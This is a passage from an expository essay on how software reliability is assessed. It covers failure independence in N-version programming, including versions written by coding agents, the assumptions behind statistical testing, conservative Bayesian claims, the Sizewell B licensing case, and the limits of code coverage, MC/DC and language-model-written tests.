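Feasible experiments also can't establish that versions fail independently at the rates that matter, though they can reveal strong dependence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and claim about three failures in 10 billion hours, when the true rate is hundreds of times higher.

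### The Knight and Leveson experiment

One experiment had already exposed such dependence. Knight and Leveson reported it in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 Pascal versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program.

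Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures at the same individual rates would have given about 127 coincidences. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

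About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all occurred at both universities, so having the same teacher doesn't explain them.

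Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students criticized the study. They called it casual classroom programming on a small problem, with weak testing and no proper development discipline. They also cited their own six-language study, in which only one pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

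Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their own programs, and that the 200 extra tests only screened the versions for the experiment. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was better than any rate the UCLA group had published. Both problems were small by industrial standards, and the UCLA specification had dictated algorithms, which left less room for programs to differ. The six-language study had also counted identical faults, but coincident failures defeat a vote, and quite different faults can cause them. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

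The objection about students is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the critics' experiments too. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they used and never claimed that voting is useless. In their data, the average three-version system failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 18 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate calculated from their failure counts would have been about one in a million, roughly 40 times lower still.

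Why would people who never spoke make programs that fail together? Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that requires no shared mistake: some inputs are harder than others. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. The chance that two separately written versions both fail is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,q(x)^2 = \bar q^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(q),$$

where $p(x)$ is the operational profile and $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ under it. Suppose that one input in a thousand is hard enough to defeat half of all programmers, and the rest defeat nobody. A single version then fails on one input in 2,000. Independence would predict a joint failure once in 4 million inputs, but the true figure is once in 4,000.

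AI coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce, and researchers have tested again whether versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents from several companies and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, even across different agents and programming languages. Three-way voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program accounted for over half of all the single-version failures, so much of that gain came from outvoting it.

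In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five versions gave 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. No pairing of models beat the best single model.

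### The four assumptions

Even a modest claim, such as one failure in a thousand demands, holds only under four assumptions:

- The tests follow the true operational profile.
- The outcome of each test is independent of the others.
- The oracle notices every failure.
- The software stays the same.

Ladkin's examples show how easily the operational profile can be wrong. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of input values. In that mode, the program gives maintainers access to its internal data instead of doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records usually contain no such episodes. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records.

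The profile also includes environmental conditions that people don't think of as inputs. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer had taken care to keep a program from depending on satellite navigation signals, and assured the assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

Independence fails when a program carries state over from one moment to the next. Ladkin describes a common proposal, in which a client has logs of 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. Under the formula for continuous running, those logs are more than enough. But the formula assumes that failure is equally likely at any moment, and an operating system a few microseconds from an inevitable crash is more likely to fail in the next moment than one that has just started.

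The client could instead count each run from start-up to shutdown as one test. Each test is then a very long sequence of timed inputs that has probably never occurred before, and Ladkin sees no practical way to show that future runs will follow the same distribution. Data from one run can also survive a restart. The Linux kernel, for example, leaves part of its memory uninitialised to help generate random numbers. Yet IEC 61508's annex on statistical testing calls the approach particularly appropriate for operating systems.

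Some reactor protection systems satisfy this assumption. They react to readings over a short period and then return to a fixed initial state, so one demand doesn't affect the next. Someone still has to prove that the reset always happens, or exclude from the count every demand where it didn't.

If the oracle, the check that decides whether each test passed, misses some failures, the claim weakens in proportion. With an oracle that catches only half of them, 4,603 clean tests support a claim of at most one failure in 500 demands instead of one in 1,000. Ladkin warns that one failure can mask another, so a log may record a broken sensor without showing that the program was also about to go wrong. Some engineers have proposed checking two versions of a program against each other to avoid working out the right answers by hand, but Knight and Leveson's results show that two versions with the same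 fault can agree on a wrong answer.

A change to the software can invalidate all the earlier test evidence, even if the change looks harmless. Ladkin retells a story in which someone noticed uninitialised memory in Linux and added code to clear it. The random number generator stopped working properly, and so did important functions that relied on it. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program, so the failure-free count has to restart after every fix. They add that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

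## Can other evidence make a modest amount of testing enough?

Assessors usually know more about a program than its test results. They may know that it is short, that an experienced team wrote it, that independent analysts checked every line, or that someone proved parts of it correct. None of this is included in the formula that gives 4,603 as the number of clean tests needed to support a claim of one failure in a thousand demands. Researchers, many of them at City University London, have worked out how to include it. In their most favourable cases, a thousand clean tests give substantial support to a claim, but only if someone can justify a strong belief about the program before testing.

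### The chance that there is nothing to find

Good development practice aims to avoid faults altogether and sometimes succeeds with simple products, though it does not establish a failure rate. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) therefore treat such practice as evidence for $P_{perf}$, the probability that the program has no relevant faults.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits the idea of a *probability of perfection* to Littlewood. A perfect program never fails, however long it runs. The A340's fuel software was correct but not perfect. Since a given program either has faults or doesn't, Rushby suggests interpreting the probability by imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem, using comparable methods. The probability of perfection is the share of those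 programs that are perfect. It is lower for harder problems and higher for better engineering.

Only an imperfect program can fail, so the chance that a program ever fails is no greater than the chance that it is imperfect, however long it is in service. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands in its life, and its owner wants to be 90% sure that it will meet them all. To show this through a failure rate, the owner must show that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, which takes about 460,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence. A 90% probability that the program is perfect gives the same assurance directly.

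Aircraft and reactors often pair a complex main system with a much simpler monitor or backup. Multiplying their failure probabilities is unsafe because the same inputs may be hard for both, a problem that also limited N-version programming. But whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on which input arrives, so Rushby multiplies the main system's failure probability by the monitor's probability of imperfection. If these are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the pair's probability of failure on a demand is at most one in 100,000. The assessor still has to allow for anything that could make both estimates wrong, such as a misunderstanding of the hazard.

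### Assuming the worst about the rest

A 90% chance that a program is perfect is not reassuring by itself. If an imperfect program would fail on one flight in a hundred, the overall risk is one in a thousand per flight. Testing also has to show that the program would rarely fail even if it does have faults.

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they predict often and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

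*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the mathematics searches all the priors compatible with those beliefs for the one that gives the worst answer. Suppose the assessor states only a probability $P$ that the program has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure probability $q$. After $n$ failure-free demands, the chance of failure on the next one is then

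$$\frac{(1-P)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^n},$$

with $q$ chosen to make this as large as possible. The worst $q$ is not 1, because the first test would expose a program that always fails. Nor is it tiny, because such a program would hardly ever fail in service. It is close to $1/n$, which is bad enough to matter but low enough for the program to have a fair chance of surviving the tests.

If $P = 0.9$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the worst $q$ is about 0.00104. A program with that $q$ gets through 1,000 demands without failing about 35% of the time, so the clean result cuts the probability that the program is faulty from 10% to 3.8%. Multiplying 0.038 by 0.00104 gives about 4 failures in 100,000 demands. An assessor who started with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would get $1/(n+2)$, or about 1 in 1,000, and would need about 25,000 clean demands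 to reach 4 in 100,000.

The answer depends heavily on the 90%:

| Prior belief that there are no faults | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 0.37 in 100,000 |

The worst case is always below $(1-P)/(Pen)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. When $P$ is high, halving the doubt, $1-P$, lowers this bound about as much as doubling the number of tests, $n$. But an assessor who claims 99% confidence when the evidence justifies only 90% understates the worst-case risk about tenfold.

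The same method improves predictions over longer periods. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for a year without failure has only a 50% chance of running a second year without failure. If the observer began with a 50% belief that the program had no faults, the chance is at least 83%, and with a 90% belief it is at least 97%. For predictions further ahead, this minimum falls towards $P$, the prior probability of no faults, because a year without failure can't support a prediction for a century.

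### Where would the 90% come from?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that confidence that a program has no relevant faults could come from the kind of track record Bertolino and Strigini wanted, here for similar products from the same organisation, or from a verification method with a known success rate. For example, if programs reach final verification with one relevant fault on average, and verification catches nine faults in ten, then at least 90% of the programs will have none left. A formal proof could also provide this confidence.

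Both routes have the same weakness. Careful scrutiny and long use revealed no faults, but nobody knows for certain that the earlier products had none, or how many faults verification missed. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat such products as having a failure probability very close to zero instead of exactly zero, which keeps the prediction conservative. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, develops the route through earlier products further. But people still have to judge whether the new product resembles the old ones.

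The judgement is also hard to check afterwards. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that safety-critical software should be good enough that neither late checks nor operation reveals any faults, so nobody can evaluate a standard by counting the faults it prevents. Rushby proposes experiments to validate the theory that leads from confidence in fault-freeness to predictions of failure-free operation. Without such results, the 90% figure is an expert's opinion, though perhaps a well-informed one.

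An assessor without a strong prior opinion needs much more testing to be cautious. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found the worst-case prior for assessors who can say how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. They took those likelihoods from a uniform prior and calculated how many failure-free demands would give 99% confidence of surviving the next 46. The uniform prior requires 4,602, while the worst prior with the same likelihoods requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. A uniform prior is therefore less cautious than it appears, because it assumes that belief is spread evenly within each range, and in this case that assumption reduces the required testing by about nine-tenths.

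If the program fails once, the uniform prior requires 9,229 demands in total, and the conservative priors require between 52,000 and 63,000. If the assessor stated only a probability of perfection, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, and no amount of further testing can raise it. This is because the failure proves that the program has a fault, and the assessor has said nothing about how likely a faulty program is to fail.

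### When more clean tests lower confidence

All these results assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is not quite sure of that. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If this is higher than the ordinary failure probability, failures come in clusters and so do successes. At the extreme, a test campaign consists entirely of failures or entirely of successes, and a program that isn't good enough can pass any number of tests. This could happen if the tests were all easy, if the generator never produced the inputs that cause failure, or if the oracle missed the failures.

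Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and needs to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The assessor also thinks there is a 1% chance that successive tests are positively correlated. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, 50,000 tests without a failure raise the worst-case confidence that the program meets the requirement to 97.5%. That confidence falls to 34% after 500,000 such tests and to below 1% after a million.

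A program that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million independent tests. If it passes them all, one of the original assumptions is wrong, and faulty testing easily explains the result. The program might also be far more reliable than expected, but the worst-case analysis leaves out that possibility because the assessor never claimed any belief in it.

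A belief that the program may have no faults changes the outcome, because a perfect program would also pass a million tests. With 70% belief in perfection and the same 1% doubt about the tests, confidence rises towards 98.6% and never falls. It can't reach 100%, because the results would also be clean if the tests could never have exposed the program's faults. A few failures can help by showing that the tests can detect faults, and a long clean run afterwards can then take confidence close to certainty. But each failure greatly increases the amount of testing required.

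Small doubts about the tests can greatly weaken the evidence if the assessor doesn't allow for the possibility that the software is perfect. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 independent tests without a failure support 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the same results support only a bound of one in ten at the same confidence. Such an assessor would probably gain more from a day spent checking the oracle than from another month of tests.

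### The protection software at Sizewell B

The best-known practical case is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its software-based primary protection system shuts down the reactor in an emergency, and a simpler hard-wired system backs it up. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing process of the early 1990s. The original requirement for the software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The evidence included testing, the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the code, but industry experts could not agree that it supported this requirement with enough confidence.

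A review of the safety case for the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the hard-wired backup could support a stronger claim than before. The regulators accepted that figure based on the production process and the code analysis. Extensive statistical testing later supported it with high confidence, but the reactor already had its licence by then, so the decision did not rest on those tests. The example does show that testing can demonstrate that software meets a moderate target, and that a second, different system can make such a target acceptable.

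Bishop and colleagues also examined an argument they had heard, that if we are fairly confident a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, we can claim one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. This can understate the risk. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. At worst, the remaining 1% could mean a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be one in 100, ten times worse than the claimed one in 1,000. Extensive failure-free operation lowers this figure by ruling out the worst possibilities.

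Statistical testing continued after Sizewell B. UK civil nuclear regulations require statistical evaluation of emergency systems, according to *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022). The regulator's safety principles also call for a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, and for an independent assessment of the test programme. Together, these provide roughly the mix of evidence that the Bayesian method needs, though the principles don't call for combining it into a number.

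### Software that has proved itself in use

Years of service can take the place of tests. Ladkin describes a colleague's company that makes software-based sensors that measure things like temperature in industrial processes. The sensors have gone decades without a software failure, but their design is older than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. As Ladkin reads the standard, using them in a new safety-critical application would nominally mean rewriting the software to follow the standard's rules, and the rewritten software would have no service record.

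A *proven in use* argument is meant to avoid this. IEC 61508's annex on statistical testing was written for existing software of this kind, and Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures. At 99% confidence, a function that acts on demand needs 46,000 failure-free demands for safety integrity level 3 and 460,000 for level 4. A continuous function needs 46 million failure-free hours for level 2 and 460 million for level 3. Ten thousand sensors running day and night accumulate 88 million hours a year, so a successful product could pass the level 2 figure in about six months and the level 3 figure in a little over five years.

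The arithmetic is so easy that people skip the harder step of showing that its assumptions hold. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) reports that, according to assessors, many developers want to put their operating hours into the table and read off a level. This generally doesn't work, because the developers have skipped that step. For example, a supplier who hears only from customers who complain can't show that the records include every failure.

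Software that stores data can sometimes still be tested as a series of separate trials. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a controller that acts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to store earlier readings, so its response depends on more than the current input. But an engineer can divide it into one part that turns the readings into a rate of rise and another that responds to the rate without storing anything. Each response can then count as a separate trial. A program that resets itself after every cycle can also be tested this way, with the whole sequence of readings in a cycle counting as one input.

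### Do software failure rates mean anything?

Daniels and Tudor think the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed". Their main objection is that a program's chance of success changes with its stored data and its surroundings, which they illustrate with the leap-day and counter examples described earlier. They add that faults cluster. In one numerical library, for example, about 80% of the components had no known defects. They also fear that statistical arguments will let companies equip aircraft with software that wasn't developed to any safety standard.

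Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answer that sampling four years without a leap day is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistics. Ladkin makes the same point in more detail. Anyone who uses the model must first define a trial, then argue that the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed. Daniels and Tudor never define a trial, and their counterexample does not meet the independence requirement.

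Littlewood, Strigini and Ladkin are right about the mathematics. Examples that don't meet a model's conditions do not refute it, and Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that this model might suit a simple safety interlock that stores no data. Reactor protection systems that reset after each demand nearly fit that description.

The critics have the stronger case about everyday practice. Littlewood and Strigini note that Daniels and Tudor cite no real cases of misuse, but Ladkin says there are many anecdotes about clients who want to use the table without further thought, and agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should. Hidden dependencies are a problem for both sides. Ladkin recommends that developers understand exactly what goes into their systems, which is sound advice but hard to follow with large third-party libraries.

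Ladkin also says that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because both amount to a million trials. Daniels and Tudor disagree. Who is right depends on the program. If every trial starts from the same state, the number of copies makes no difference. But if the program slowly fills its memory and crashes after two hours, all the one-hour runs will succeed and the long run will fail.

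Refusing to estimate how often software fails can also misdirect safety work. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a system in which software and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. The mechanical part fails with probability one in 100 and the third part with probability one in 100,000. Analysts commonly enter an absurdly low figure for the software, such as $10^{-31}$, so the third part appears to be the main risk and engineers concentrate on improving it. If the evidence supports only one in 100 for the software, and the two failures are independent, the software and the mechanical part fail together with probability one in 10,000. That is ten times the third part's failure probability, so the engineers should have concentrated on the backed-up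 pair.

Ashmore also found that large numbers of tests can take little time. An ordinary test setup ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, including the oracle. At that speed, 32 cores would take less than eight minutes to run the 4.6 million tests needed to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million. This applies to small programs that handle each input separately, and the tests still need a realistic operational profile. Ashmore accepts that the approach won't suit every program and doubts that standards will ever require it.

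For airliners, both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour before an aircraft enters service. Daniels and Tudor would instead rely on good requirements, formal methods and the standard DO-178C. They point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard, or to its predecessor, failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but point out that this is also a statistical argument, and a loose one. A proper version would have to show how many systems actually met the target and that following the standard was the reason. The result would be a rough probability that the next aircraft's software will also meet the target, which is the kind of prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Littlewood and Strigini expect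 that this belief alone would leave too high a chance of a catastrophe during the aircraft type's lifetime, and that evidence from testing and operation would have to reduce it.

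## What does code coverage show, and what does it miss?

DO-178C requires tests to exercise all of the code, by a criterion that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, though it sets no failure rate for software. Measures of how much of the code the tests exercise are called *structural coverage*. A tool can compute them by recording which parts of the program ran, and people easily take a score of 100% as a sign that the program works.

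### Statements, decisions and conditions

Suppose a program should sound an alarm if a pump is running (A) and the pressure is high (B), or if someone has pressed the emergency button (C). A, B and C are each a *condition*, and the whole expression, (A and B) or C, is a *decision*.

*Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every statement at least once. One test in which the alarm sounds may be enough. *Decision coverage* also requires every decision to come out both true and false, so it needs a second test in which the alarm stays silent. Neither test has to involve the emergency button, so a program that ignored the button could pass both.

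Testing every combination would take eight tests here, and over a million for a decision with 20 conditions. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, is a compromise. Each decision and each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Four tests do this for the alarm:

| Test | A | B | C | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
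| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
| FTF | false | true | false | silent |
| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| TFT | true | false | true | sounds |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the alarm changes, so A affects the alarm on its own. TTF and TFF isolate B in the same way, and TFF and TFT isolate C. A decision with $n$ separate conditions typically needs $n+1$ tests, so 20 conditions need about 21 tests.

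The four tests catch many mistakes. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the alarm would sound on FTF. But if the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", all four tests would still pass and would satisfy MC/DC for the faulty program. The faulty program goes wrong only when the pump is stopped and someone presses the button, a case none of the four tests covers. Because the tests cover only four of the eight possible inputs, $2^{8-4} = 16$ different alarm rules fit the results.

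DO-178C requires MC/DC, decision coverage and statement coverage at level A, the most critical level. Level B requires decision and statement coverage, level C only statement coverage, and level D none of the three. MC/DC became mandatory for level A in 1992 with DO-178B and has since spread to car software, according to *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and compiler implementations*.

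The strict version of MC/DC changes one condition and holds all the others fixed, which is impossible if the same variable appears twice in a decision. DO-178C therefore also accepts "masking" MC/DC, which lets other conditions change as long as they can't account for the new outcome. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, remarks that people have argued much more about what MC/DC means than about how it helps to find errors.

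### Using coverage to check the tests

Under DO-178C, testers derive their tests from the requirements, including the tests for abnormal inputs, and then measure which code those tests never exercised. Pothon explains that only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage. A note about numbers of test cases was moved from the standard into a supporting document because readers might have taken it as permission to write tests from the structure of the code.

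In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, written at Boeing for the FAA, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) explain why testers need two kinds of coverage. Checking that every requirement has a test generally finds functions the developers forgot to implement, while checking that the tests ran all the code generally finds functions nobody asked for. If some code never ran, someone has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose. Developers who replace tests with proof need another way to find such code.

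A tester who skips this investigation can usually still raise the coverage score by reading the unexecuted branch and writing a test that reaches it. But the code shows only how to reach the branch, not what the program should do there. The easiest choice is to use the program's current behavior as the expected result. The test then raises coverage to 100% and removes the warning without showing whether the branch is correct.

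### Fully covered code can be wrong

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) lists ten real faults in early software for an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to a patient. The pump was built for medical device research, and finding the faults took extensive verification. Several are of kinds that tests with full coverage can easily miss.

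Code coverage doesn't reveal missing checks. When the pump first entered therapy mode, it could start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir because the program didn't check the reservoir. A coverage tool reports only on code that exists, so it has no line to mark as unexecuted.

Tests can satisfy a coverage criterion and still miss a wrong threshold. The pump should give an extra dose only when the alarm level is below 2, but one mode also gave doses at level 2. Tests at levels 1 and 3 would pass, because the pump correctly gives a dose at level 1 and none at level 3. These two tests also satisfy MC/DC, which for a single condition requires only that the decision be true in one test and false in another. They miss the error because it occurs only at level 2.

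Line coverage can miss faults that depend on stored state. After an extra dose, the pump should block further requests from the patient for a while. If someone stopped the infusion during the dose, the pump skipped this lockout, and the patient could request another dose immediately after a restart. Separate tests could run every line involved without ever producing that sequence.

The pump's software assumed that each time step lasted exactly one second. If a step took longer or shorter, the pump could miss actions due at set intervals. Code coverage would not reveal this fault, because the same lines run in the same order however long a step takes.

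The pump could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel the same infusion. Tests that make one request at a time cover the code for both requests without exposing this fault.

Code coverage can also miss wrong data. A program that looks up doses in a table runs the same code for every row, so one test covers the code but checks only one row. DO-178C has separate objectives for verifying the values in configuration files. A trained neural network is an extreme case, since its behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers and one input may run all of its code. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures, such as neuron coverage.

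Components can also fail to work together even when tests fully cover each one. If one sends an altitude in feet and another reads it as metres, the tests of each component can pass with 100% coverage. Under DO-178C, developers analyse how well the requirements-based tests exercised the data and control that pass between components. Pothon stresses that this analysis assesses the tests, not the interfaces themselves, which are verified in separate reviews of the design and code.

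Coverage also doesn't depend on whether the tests check anything. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a test suite with no oracles at all can reach 100% coverage.

### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

A test suite can't find a fault in code it never runs, so coverage must be related to fault detection to some degree. Researchers disagree about how much coverage reveals beyond that.

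Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites for each system at each fixed size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). They measured each suite's effectiveness by counting how many mutants (deliberately altered copies of the program) it detected.

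Across suites of all sizes, those with higher coverage tended to detect more mutants, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95 (1 would mean they always did). Among suites of the same size, the correlation was weaker. It dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, and from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a library for dates. Much of the apparent benefit of high coverage therefore came from having more tests.

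The suites ranked almost identically on statement, decision and modified condition coverage, so stricter criteria hardly helped. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement might raise costs without necessarily raising quality, but their data support this only weakly. They measured a related criterion rather than MC/DC itself, and their suites rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found most of the benefit.

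Six years later, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, disputed the practice of fixing the size of the suite. They argued that developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, and the number of tests follows from that. Size and coverage therefore rise together, and holding one fixed necessarily weakens the measured effect of the other, whichever of them improves fault detection.

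They also found a statistical problem in studies that ask whether a test suite detects one particular fault. In one example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests expose a fault in a JavaScript compiler. A suite made up of a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Because nearly every suite detects the fault, even a perfect measure of test quality could reach a correlation with detection of only 0.56, which a reader might mistake for a moderate link. This criticism applies less to the 2014 study, which counted detections across thousands of mutants.

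Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests for 231 real faults in Java programs. They picked developer-written tests at random and kept each one that raised coverage, repeating this 100 times per fault. At every suite size, these suites were on average more likely to detect the fault than randomly chosen ones. Until coverage was complete, choosing by coverage also did at least as well as choosing by mutants. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, but undetected mutants still could. The best method was to reach full coverage, then add tests that detected more mutants.

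The same data show why full coverage is a poor reason to stop testing. When the researchers reduced a suite that found the fault to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. When they instead reduced suites in a way that preserved which mutants were detected, most of the smaller suites still found the fault.

### Tests written to satisfy MC/DC

Gay and colleagues tested MC/DC on the kind of software for which it is mandatory, which neither of those studies did. They used seven systems. Four came from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, one was a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two were parts of the infusion pump. For each system they planted 250 faults, one at a time. They then used a *model checker*, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours, to generate inputs that satisfied MC/DC as far as possible. They removed redundant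 tests and compared each suite with random tests of the same total length.

The table gives the median percentage of planted faults that the tests found. The tests in the last column had to satisfy *observable MC/DC*, a stricter criterion that also requires each condition's effect to have a path to one of the program's outputs.

| System | MC/DC tests | Random tests of the same length | MC/DC tests that also checked internal values | Observable MC/DC tests |
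|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Cockpit display, first part | 18.6 | 36.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Cockpit display, second part | 79.8 | 86.0 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 72.3 | 26.9 |
| Infusion pump, management | 31.6 | 11.3 | 69.6 | 43.3 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 78.9 | 58.3 |

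On all four avionics systems, tests generated for MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests, apparently because many of the faults they triggered never produced a wrong output. The same MC/DC tests found far more faults when the oracle compared internal values as well as outputs (fourth column). MC/DC requires a condition to change its own decision, but later code may discard the result. Observable MC/DC removed most of this weakness on these systems.

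The docking and pump systems gave the opposite result. Random inputs rarely reached much of their code, so tests aimed at that code had a large advantage. Even so, MC/DC tests missed more than half the faults when they checked only outputs.

The study also supports the standard's intended use of coverage. On the vertical flight guidance system, coverage helped the researchers choose among existing tests. They started with random tests and kept subsets that preserved MC/DC coverage. These subsets found 81.9% of the faults, compared with 76.6% for random suites of the same size and 59.3% for tests generated only to satisfy MC/DC.

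### When language models write the code and the tests

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, repeated the comparison for machine-written code. Five language models wrote 233,300 Python programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded faults that a quarter or more of the available tests exposed, then kept the hardest one for each model and task, which left 6,066. A language model also wrote tests for these programs, and from those tests the researchers drew suites with the highest coverage available.

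A coverage score doesn't distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from the correct one, and *detects* it if the test's oracle then rejects that output. In one study, suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage (a close relative of decision coverage) triggered 38.9%, and those chosen to detect mutants triggered 32.2%. Each kind of suite detected only about 1–2% of the faults.

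The tests triggered a third of the faults but detected almost none of them, mostly because their oracles, the expected results they check against, were wrong. A model that writes tests for a faulty program tends to record what the program does as the expected result. When the model saw only the task description and not the code, detection improved from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but the average gain was only about 6.6%. The low detection rates partly reflect the choice of hard faults, and half of the programs came from deliberately flawed task descriptions. The models were also mostly small, inexpensive ones. These factors don't explain the gap between triggering faults and detecting them.

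*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that line and branch coverage correlated only weakly with the share of mutants detected (0.11 and 0.10, respectively). Nearly all the suites had line coverage close to 100%, so it varied too little to correlate strongly with mutant detection or to help anyone tell the good suites from the poor ones.

### Mutation testing

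The main alternative to coverage is to measure directly how well the tests detect faults. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, for instance by changing a constant, reversing a condition or removing a call. It runs the tests on each mutant, which is "killed" if any test that passed on the original fails. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

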